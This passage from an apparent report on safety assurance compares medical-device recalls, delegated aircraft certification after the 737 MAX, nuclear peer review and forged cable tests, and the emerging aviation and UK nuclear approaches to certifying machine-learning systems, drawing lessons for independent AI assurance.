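Neither study had data on how often doctors used each device. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's sample but accounted for 92% of recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to rushed launches. Higher sales could also explain the difference, since a device in thousands of hospitals has more chances to fail and attract complaints. The team counted the units recalled, but this doesn't show how many were in use.

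Under-reporting is harder to correct. Ren's team combined US adverse-event reports with safety notices from 18 European countries, but found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Lee's study excluded software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so a maker could fix a dangerous fault without being counted. A low recall count may mean that a device is safe, or that nobody has examined it closely. Lee and colleagues propose that clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would at least ensure that someone checks the device.

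A hospital can also check a vendor's figures on its own patients. In the best-known example, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) examined a model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported AUC scores of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In Michigan the score was 0.63, and the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis despite raising alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Differences in how each side defined sepsis may explain part of the gap, but the hospital still needed to know how well the model worked on its own patients.

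### Continuous assurance

In continuous assurance, a team updates the assurance case as field data arrive and as the system changes. *AssuranceOps*, by the assurance provider DNV, describes how to build this into the software that developers already use to train, release and monitor models. The team specifies which events call for a new review of each claim. The X-ray model's safety case, for example, covers two named machines. If the hospital installed a third, the software would mark the claim about missed collapsed lungs as unsupported for that machine until someone tested the model on it.

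According to DNV, people who maintain assurance cases by hand often update them only sporadically, so the cases stop describing the systems in use. DNV recommends dividing each case into modules, so that a change to one part doesn't require costly recertification of the whole. This seems sensible when the change is a new camera mount or alarm screen. It is riskier when the change is retraining a neural network, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour on inputs the developers never meant to affect. DNV's main example, a vision system for autonomous ships, is illustrative and includes no cost figures.

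Before each release, Waymo tests the new software against acceptance criteria. In its safety case, the company explains why it considers the system safe enough to drive without a person. It then uses the crash record to check whether this process has worked in practice.

The crash record pools many software versions. Waymo explains that splitting it by version would leave too few crashes for reliable comparisons. At the average rate so far, a new release would have about 0.1 serious-injury crashes in its first 10 million miles. Even a release that tripled that rate would have about a 72% chance of covering the distance without one. Less severe crashes would reveal a fault sooner, but only if the fault causes those crashes too. Most of the evidence that new software is safe therefore still has to come from tests before release.

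Updating the evidence also takes a lot of work. Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable to keep reading crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow. A language model could read them faster, but it would have to rely on what the operators wrote. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The language model identified only 7 of them from the text, and Jang used the recorded contact points for the main analysis. IIHS concluded that the present US reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of these fleets continuously. Regulators could remove one obstacle fairly cheaply by requiring every operator to report its driverless miles along with its crashes.

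## The aviation record of certification by manufacturers' own staff

Commercial flying is very safe, and aircraft manufacturers' own employees do most of the work of certifying new designs. Under this arrangement, called delegated certification, a regulator lets approved staff of the manufacturer make certification findings on its behalf. Aviation has used delegated certification for decades, so its record shows what can happen when a company pays the people who assess it.

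### How the US approves an aircraft

A manufacturer that wants approval for a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides which safety rules apply. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation or flight test, and its engineers produce the evidence. Someone must then make a finding, a formal judgement that the evidence satisfies the rule. When the findings are complete, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it.

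US law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to a "qualified private person", as FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. For a long time, many of these designees were individual engineers. JDA Solutions' *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a blog post from an aviation consultancy, says designees were attractive because they could do in weeks what might take the agency months, and might have worked with the same FAA engineers for years.

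The FAA expanded delegation to organisations with the rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). A manufacturer with this authorisation, known as an ODA, runs a unit of its own employees who make findings for the FAA. The company selects and manages them, and the FAA supervises the unit. An FAA order from late 2025 continues the shift away from individual designees. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025) quotes the agency's reason, that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individuals.

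About 75 such organisations exist, including airlines and engine makers as well as aircraft manufacturers, according to JDA Solutions' *FAA's lethargic Aircraft Certification must have IMMEDIATE HELP*. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* reports US government auditors' estimate that manufacturers do more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts. That estimate predates the 2020 reforms and does not show who made the riskiest findings.

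European manufacturers also check much of their own work, but none of their employees legally acts as the regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a company as a design organisation. Engineers who did not produce the evidence check it before the company declares that its design complies. EASA chooses which parts to examine itself according to risk.

| Question | US delegated unit | European design organisation |
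|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company picks the staff; the FAA approves the unit and now also its new members | The company picks its checking engineers; EASA approves the organisation |
| Who pays? | The company pays the unit's salaries | The company pays its engineers, and pays fees to EASA |
| Who sets the criteria? | The FAA sets the rules; the company proposes how to show compliance | EASA sets the rules; the company proposes how to show compliance |
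| Who sees the report? | The FAA receives the data; the public sees little | EASA receives the declaration and can inspect the evidence; the public sees little |
| Who decides what follows? | The FAA grants or refuses the type certificate | EASA grants or refuses the type certificate, but the company can approve minor changes |

*Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that members of a US unit ultimately answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, although the company pays them. The European arrangement avoids this double loyalty and makes it clearer who is responsible, but the people who check the evidence still face commercial pressure.

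### What happened with the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented failure under delegated certification. The FAA approved it in March 2017 as the 12th derivative of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

Both crashes involved a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some steep manoeuvres. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors.

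Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a small change. At a meeting in May 2012, only two lines in 482 slides mentioned it, describing a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds (Insurance Journal, 2020). DeFazio and Larsen, who led the US House investigation, later wrote to the Transportation Department's Inspector General about a Boeing plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, Speed Trim. One of Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees who make findings for the FAA, was involved.

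In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser more than four times as far. A change like this should prompt engineers to ask again how bad a malfunction could be, because the answer determines how much evidence they need. Aviation uses roughly this scale:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours | A |
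| Hazardous: serious injuries or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". At the highest rate allowed for that category, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have 30 such failures a year, compared with one in about 330 years at the limit for "catastrophic" failures. The rules also forbid a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor.

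The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that a revised assessment in 2016 rated the event catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. According to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. In another analysis, Boeing had identified the failure of an angle sensor as potentially catastrophic but accepted it as extremely unlikely. Boeing considered that analysis an internal document, and the rules did not require the company to give the FAA a copy.

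Business Jet Traveler also reports that one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated activation and faulty sensors, but did not pass them to the FAA. Communication failed within the FAA too. Courthouse News quotes the Inspector General's finding that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the changes, while certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training did not.

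The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how much the outcome depended on the crew. The day before the first crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same Lion Air aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which two switches would cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches. The next day's crew fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft hit the sea. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes.

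After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the malfunction. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a design fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

### Separating delegation from analysis

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, went further and blamed "regulatory capture", along with Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of transparency. It argued that the rules needed repair if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months.

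Some of the failures could have happened under any certification arrangement. Relying on a single sensor was a design error, and so was expecting pilots to recognise the problem within seconds while a faulty sensor set off several other warnings. FAA engineers could have made the same mistake about reaction times, because it was in the agency's own guidelines. DOT OIG also found that the FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in existing aircraft models. An analysis such as STPA, which is used to identify when a working function could give a dangerous command, might have exposed the problem regardless of who carried it out.

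Other failures concern what Boeing disclosed. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA training staff about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The pilots dealt with the FAA on Boeing's behalf, so full review by government engineers would not by itself have prevented the deception.

Delegation was still part of the problem. An authorised representative who knew about a danger did not tell the regulator. DOT OIG found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were adequately independent, and that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance certification work with oversight. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied reported undue pressure. Most plausibly, bad analysis produced the hazard and delegation removed some of the chances to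 catch it. It is uncertain whether a regulator doing all the work itself would have stopped the design, particularly as some FAA staff knew about the more powerful MCAS and others let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash.

The MAX cannot settle whether the European arrangement is safer either. EASA approved the aircraft in 2017 too, relying heavily on the FAA's work.

### The 2020 reforms and the position in 2026

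Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before delegating findings about that feature. It must also approve new members of a manufacturer's unit, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties.

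These provisions address specific failures in the MAX case, but they leave the unit members on the company's payroll. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and layoff decisions. The FAA's 2025 *ODA Webinar Presentation* shows that the agency has kept a special team to investigate alleged interference. Two of DOT OIG's 14 recommendations were still open in 2026. One is for the FAA to update its rule on changed versions of existing aircraft, such as the MAX.

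The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for 787s in 2022 because of production problems. In July 2026 it decided to return this task to Boeing for all aircraft of both types. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency and the company had alternated weeks doing the final checks since September 2025 and had reached similar findings. This sensible trial suggests that Boeing's inspectors were not noticeably more lenient than the government's, at least while they knew that the FAA would compare the results. However, the comparison could not reveal defects that both groups missed.

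In January 2024, a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air, and investigators found that the factory had left out the bolts that should have held it. The FAA was doing the final approvals for every MAX at the time, so the aircraft had passed a government check. An inspector cannot easily see a missing bolt behind the cabin wall of a finished aircraft. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that handing the final checks back to Boeing would let inspectors concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. That could improve safety if the FAA does the earlier work well. However, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, summarises a 2024 Inspector General audit that found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of production.

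Approval of new designs has remained separate and slower. The FAA cleared the largest MAX, the 737 MAX 10, in October 2026 after extensive reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

### The case for keeping delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to a very good safety record. The Senate committee gives 2017 as the safest year on record for world aviation, with 12.2 deaths per billion passengers. Airlines carried 4.1 billion passengers on scheduled flights that year, so the rate implies about 50 deaths. By then, manufacturers' staff were already doing most of the certification work in the US.

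The record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with a high level of safety, but not that delegation produced it, because accident investigation, pilot training, maintenance and backup systems all contribute. Researchers have nothing to compare the record with, because no regulator has certified a similar group of modern airliners without the manufacturer's help. Crashes are also so rare that oversight could weaken for years before the accident figures showed it.

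Expertise is a stronger argument for letting manufacturers' staff do certification work. Boeing's engineers know the design in far more detail than a visiting official could, and they can question the colleagues who made each decision. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The agency had an interest in defending its system, but even a much lower figure would be a large expense.

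A regulator that delegates still needs enough experts to decide what it must examine itself. For MCAS, the FAA lacked the information to make that decision and, in some offices, the staff time. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second crash. Reserving the novel and dangerous features for government engineers and delegating the routine ones seems a better use of scarce experts than delegating everything or nothing, but it works only if someone notices when a feature is no longer routine.

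JDA Solutions objects that investigators never found the same failings in other manufacturers' units. The objection is a fair warning against judging 75 organisations by one, but nobody examined the others as closely as Congress examined Boeing. The consultancy also works in the industry that benefits from delegation.

### Why learned behaviour does not fit the software standard

Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, developers write precise requirements, trace each piece of code back to them and test that the code meets them. The demands increase from level D to level A. Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash on record was caused by a failure of software certified under DO-178. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are not a clear exception. The House Transportation Committee found that MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, did not meet its own design requirements,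 but the software still reacted to a false sensor reading as Boeing had built it to react to a real one. Checking the code against its specification would probably not have exposed that danger.

This method is hard to apply to a neural network. Engineers can write the requirement "locate the intended runway", but they can't identify which numbers inside the network carry it out, because the network learned those numbers in training. Conventional measures of test coverage are also much less useful. Testers normally check that their tests have run all the code, but a network may perform nearly all its multiplications on every image. Testing a single image could therefore produce almost complete coverage and reveal very little about how the network handles haze.

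*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty of certifying AI to standards that assume deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. That is only part of the problem, because a network that has finished training can be repeatable and still behave in ways nobody anticipated. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service and which the agency expects will need extra monitoring.

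### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a system learns from data. Developers must also give adequate confidence that the result will work on new data and withstand changed conditions. EASA set out the process in a 2024 concept paper. For the runway camera, it might go like this:

1. The company plans the whole process and shows how it fits with conventional certification.
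2. Engineers set requirements for the network and define its operating conditions, including ranges for daylight, camera blur and approach angle. Independent experts would be useful here, since EASA asks for a review by people who know the subject.
3. The team collects images and records where they came from, how people labelled them and why they represent the operating conditions. It keeps separate sets for training, for choosing between versions and for the final test.
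4. Engineers choose the network's design and training method, train it and record their decisions.
5. Testers check the trained network on the images they held back, and measure how it responds to disturbances such as glare.
6. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. This can change its answers, for example because the computer stores numbers less precisely.
7. Testers check the converted network on that computer, and then check the complete landing system against its requirements.

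EASA draws the process as a W made of two Vs. The first covers the design and training of the network, and the second covers its installation on the real hardware. Once the system is in service, recorded data should show whether conditions have drifted from those in the training images. Compared with DO-178C, the main addition is that developers have to justify the data as carefully as the code.

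A developer who completes every step may still lack enough evidence for the most critical functions. According to the 2024 paper, EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Existing research fits these limits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites demonstrations up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs, and a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level.

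These limits work only if someone rates the hazard correctly. If MCAS had been a neural network, Boeing's "major" rating would have put it at level C, within the range that EASA is prepared to consider. A careful record of the training data would not have corrected the mistaken rating.

### The status of the new rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under supervision, and include requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026. EASA had still not replied to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

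EASA (2026) also released a draft third version of its concept paper in June. The draft covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and systems with greater autonomy, including operations with no human present. The concept papers show applicants what the agency is likely to ask for, but they are not binding.

Industry is writing the detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a joint committee that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed in 2019. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December and supporting documents due in mid-2027. Seven years is a long time in AI, but rushing an aircraft standard could do more harm than delaying it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*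 (2025) says the standard builds on DO-178C and that regulators will probably accept it as a way to show compliance.

### Using this record to judge AI assurance services

The MAX case shows that an assessor backed by expert knowledge and legal authority can still fail to stop a dangerous product. Investigators chose the case because of the crashes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often delegation fails. It also includes no comparison between employees and outside assessors, so it cannot be used to estimate how much safer an independent AI assurance service would be.

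Of the problems in the aviation record, disclosure is probably the one that applies best to AI. The FAA could refuse Boeing a certificate, yet it did not receive the analysis that mattered. An assessor hired by an AI developer for a few weeks may have no power to refuse approval. The contract should therefore require the developer to report any later change in the system's capabilities, hand over internal hazard analyses and let its staff speak to the assessor without going through a manager. Assessors should reconsider the original hazard rating whenever the system gains new capabilities, as MCAS did in 2016.

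Aviation's successes are harder to transfer to AI. Aviation regulators can ground a fleet, and they have publicly funded accident investigators and agreed limits on failures. Many uses of AI have no agreed limit. An aircraft design may also stay much the same for years, whereas a developer can replace an AI model in weeks. Outside assessors who embed staff in AI companies still pay those staff themselves, so a developer's managers cannot cut their salaries as Boeing's managers could cut those of its own certification staff. The assessors may still worry about losing access or a future contract, and the aviation record offers little evidence of how strong that pressure would be.

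## The nuclear record of public expert bodies and peer review

A company that runs a nuclear plant remains responsible for its safety, even when outsiders inspect it or provide expertise. The company needs a licence from a regulator, which sets conditions, inspects the plant and can shut it down. The regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the US and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in the UK. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), an operator that uses a contractor's AI product remains legally accountable for it and needs enough in-house knowledge to judge it.

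Outside assurance comes from technical support organisations that advise regulators, from other operators, and from inspectors hired to check components. The main example of review by other operators is the US industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

| Question | Technical support organisation | INPO | Component inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The state or the regulator | Nobody can shop around: every US operator belongs, and INPO picks the team | Usually the manufacturer or the buyer |
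| Who pays? | The state, the operators or both | Members, through dues based on their number of sites and reactors | Usually the manufacturer or the buyer |
| Who sets the criteria? | Lawmakers and the regulator | INPO, with the industry's help | Engineering codes and the purchase contract |
| Who sees the report? | The regulator, and sometimes the public | The company and its insurer; the regulator sees part and the public almost nothing | The buyer, and the regulator if it asks |
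| Who decides what follows? | The regulator | The company, under pressure from INPO and other operators | The buyer accepts or rejects the part; the regulator can order a replacement |

### Expert bodies that advise the regulator

In Germany, state ministries supervise nuclear plants under federal oversight. They take much of their technical advice from the TÜVs, which are private inspection organisations. The operator reimburses the cost, but the ministry chooses the expert, so the operator cannot replace a strict expert with a lenient one. The federal government has its own adviser, a non-profit company called GRS. The TÜVs have held 46% of GRS, the same share as the federal government. This is a weakness because GRS may have to comment on questions that a TÜV has already assessed for a state.

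France used to have separate public bodies for nuclear safety expertise and decisions. IRSN, an institute with about 1,700 staff, did research and assessed operators' safety files. ASN, a regulator with about 500, made the decisions. The state paid most of IRSN's costs and operators paid a levy. Because IRSN published its opinions, anyone could see when ASN departed from them.

In early 2023, the French government proposed merging the nuclear regulator, ASN, with its technical expert body, IRSN. Parliament refused, then approved a revised plan in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work in January 2025. Supporters wanted faster decisions, since France was planning new reactors while extending the lives of old ones. They also argued that a regulator should have its experts in-house, as the US NRC largely does. Unions and many IRSN staff objected that experts would come under pressure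 to give the answers decision-makers wanted, and that the public would no longer see disagreements between the two bodies. They also feared that a reorganisation would slow work at a busy time.

The American and British regulators show that in-house expertise is not reckless in itself. The more serious objection seems to be that the public loses sight of disagreements between experts and decision-makers. The 2024 law leaves ASNR to set its own internal rules for separating assessment from decision-making. Those rules will protect the public only if the experts' opinions are still published in their original form. ASNR is too new for its safety record to settle the argument, which is also relevant to how governments organise public AI institutes.

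### Why US operators began to review one another

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew there had also cut back the water. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

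The industry founded INPO later that year to share such lessons and raise standards. INPO describes its plant reviews in its own chapter of NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Full reviews take place about every four years, with a smaller visit in between. A full review team has traditionally had 18 to 25 experts, including staff from other plants, and it watches crews deal with simulated emergencies. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the company's chief executive in person.

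INPO has a budget of about $110 million, or $5 million per member, and borrows about a third of its technical staff from the industry for 18 to 24 months at a time. It expected another 650 people from the industry to help with short assignments in 2025. Visiting reviewers learn how other plants work, so the reviews also spread good practice.

### What gives the ratings force

INPO cannot take away a licence, but if a company ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, and a plant's results affect the premiums it pays. Since the members of a mutual share its losses, each has a financial reason to want the others inspected properly.

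Operators also share liability for harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, owners must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for each large US reactor. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every owner contributes up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's reactor.

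Jack Devanney, a reactor designer and critic of the NRC, argues that this "suicide pact" led operators to create INPO, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The second point is plausible, but the first probably overstates the pool's influence. The pool existed before Three Mile Island, and in 1979 operators could be charged only $5 million per reactor. They had more to lose if another accident turned the public against nuclear power or led the government to close plants. The larger liability came later, and may better explain why INPO has lasted than why it began.

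The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure can depend on a regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a damning assessment to the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's two top executives soon left.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

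US plants have become more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of their maximum output. INPO now reports that the median plant is able to supply more than 93% of its maximum output, a measure called the capability factor. The two measures differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the improvement. INPO also reports far fewer unplanned shutdowns and more reliable safety systems, which are more closely related to safety than output is.

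It is much harder to tell how much of this was due to INPO. Every US operator has been a member throughout, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed, which raised the average. Electricity deregulation later gave many owners a stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's own lobby group, NEI, credits INPO along with the operators' safety culture, a strong regulator and the NRC's focus on the largest risks.

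INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been overseeing the plant. INPO started special reviews of this type of corrosion the following year.

Outsiders also struggle to check INPO's account of its own progress. INPO aims by 2030 to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as possible precursors to worse ones. In its chapter for the NRC report, dated January 2025, INPO wrote that this "is proving to be challenging". A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place said the industry had beaten its annual target every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true if the later targets are steeper. Place also said that just under 70%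 of plants were in the category that needs least attention, and that INPO wanted 90% there by 2030. INPO assigns the categories itself, so it could move closer to this target by rating plants more leniently, and the public could not easily tell.

### The argument over secrecy

People who live near a plant cannot find out whether INPO rated it 1 or 4. In response to a freedom-of-information request, the NRC treated the INPO reports in its files as confidential commercial information (NRC, 2019). In a case brought by a campaign group, a federal appeals court had ruled in 1992 that the government could withhold information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not normally publish.

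INPO replies that plant staff speak frankly only because they know the reports will stay private. Naming a plant as one of the worst in the country could bring lawsuits, and managers who expected that would have good reason to hide problems. This is a reasonable argument for confidential reviews in addition to public regulation. The NRC publishes its own inspection findings, may observe some INPO reviews if the plant agrees, and receives some of INPO's data. If INPO discovers a breach of federal rules, it must make sure the NRC learns of it. In GAO (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, the members of Congress who had requested the work observed that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own if the NRC used them properly.

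The case for secrecy would be much weaker without a public regulator, because nobody outside the industry could tell whether a reviewer was strict or lenient.

Outsiders have a larger role in INPO's accreditation of training programmes. INPO's staff evaluate each programme, but a separate five-member panel decides whether to accredit it, and three of the panel's members must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC checks each year that the process satisfies its training rule. This seems a good way to use the industry's knowledge without leaving the industry to judge itself.

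Operators also review each other internationally through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they set up after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre. Pressure on operators is harder to apply across borders because they do not share an insurer or a regulator. Tokyo Electric was a WANO member before the 2011 accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant.

### Contracted inspection and the forged cable tests

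Thousands of safety components come from outside suppliers, so buyers rely on test certificates. In South Korea, a cable maker hired a testing company to show that its control cables would keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of a reactor accident. Some samples failed, and the testing company changed the results to passes. The state-owned engineering firm responsible for checking the reports approved them. Prosecutors later charged people at several of the companies involved.

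An anonymous tip exposed the forgery in 2013, after the cables had been installed in several reactors. The regulator ordered two reactors to shut down and kept a third offline while workers replaced the cables. Ordinary plant inspections had not revealed the problem, because a cable that would fail in an accident can look and work like a good one in normal operation.

The contract let the cable maker decide who did the test and who received the results first. A buyer could reduce the danger by choosing the laboratory or getting the raw data directly from it. An assessor of an AI system should be similarly wary of a summary of test scores prepared by the developer or by a company the developer pays. Repeating a few tests from scratch would protect the assessor better than reading the summary carefully.

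### How UK nuclear regulation approaches AI

UK nuclear law mostly sets goals, and operators must show how they will meet them. They have to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" and justify this in a safety case, so they can propose an AI system without waiting for a rule about AI. In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the safety consultancy Adelard judged the regulator's principles strong but found that the guidance needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to machine learning.

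From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR ran a "sandbox" in which regulators and operators worked through draft safety arguments for AI without making a licensing decision. The AI systems they discussed all used narrow models that do not learn after training.

One system would read X-ray images of welds. A first model looks for defects, and a second decides which need action. A radiographer then reviews the films with serious defects, but only a sample of those the system has cleared. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect at least 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. An assessor could show that the system meets this target by testing it on 29 such defects, if it caught every one. If the two models' mistakes are independent, each must be right about 95% of the time for the pair to reach 90%.

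Most of the films the system wrongly clears would not be checked again, so safety would depend on the plant's other layers of protection. The developers also train and test the models only on images that contain defects, so their tests cannot measure how often the system would flag a sound weld. Such false alarms could cancel much of the estimated £20 million saving on a new plant.

Another system would sort nuclear waste. A model picks out certain items by sight, currently detecting about 80% of them, and a separate gamma detector checks the radioactivity of the items picked. This should catch wrong picks, but it would not catch items the model missed unless the detector also scans the rest. The present manual method sends no items to the wrong category, and the operators want the same from the new system.

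ONR found no fundamental reason why these ideas would be incompatible with UK regulation, but said approval would depend on the detailed design. The report is not a formal regulatory position. The project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI. That aim is in tension with a regulator's duty to refuse unsafe proposals, so ONR sensibly says a separate, independent team would assess any real application.

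### Tiers of risk and the limits of monitors

Two further papers by Adelard set out how regulation could develop. ONR commissioned both, but they are research advice and not ONR policy. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades risk by how much a failure would affect a plant's safety functions and how easily anyone would notice it:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
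|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

A second scale grades risk by autonomy. Systems that only give information or advice rank as low risk, those with limited control as medium, and fully autonomous ones as high. These grades are relative, so an advisory system could still be very dangerous if it misled operators during an emergency. A system's label can also understate its autonomy. The weld reader may look like an adviser, but when it clears a film that nobody reads again, it has in effect made the decision.

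The grades leave out how often failures happen, because Adelard considers this very hard to estimate for unfamiliar inputs. This is a large omission in the nuclear industry, which usually assesses risk by multiplying consequences by probabilities.

The route map would start with uses that barely affect safety, such as predicting when a pump needs maintenance. It would then move to safety-related functions that conventional monitors can keep within limits, followed by functions that are harder to monitor but have a safe state to fall back on. Safety-critical uses would come last, under tight restrictions, and some might never be acceptable.

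Monitors can do only part of the work. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains why for three types:

- **Environment monitors** check that the inputs are of the kind the system was designed for. A simple rule can reject an X-ray film that is too dark, but recognising an unfamiliar kind of weld may require another trained model with similar weaknesses. Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to catch such inputs.
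- **Health monitors** look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. A model's "confidence" score is not a true probability, so engineers should not put it into a reliability calculation.
- **Behaviour monitors** restrict what the system can do, for example by preventing it from opening a valve too far. They work well when engineers can define a safe range. They are of little use for the weld reader, because "no defect" is a perfectly normal answer even when it is wrong.

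Tighter limits make a system safer but can remove the reason for using AI. Adelard, like Bloomfield and Rushby, therefore wants engineers to justify the whole system rather than the AI component alone.

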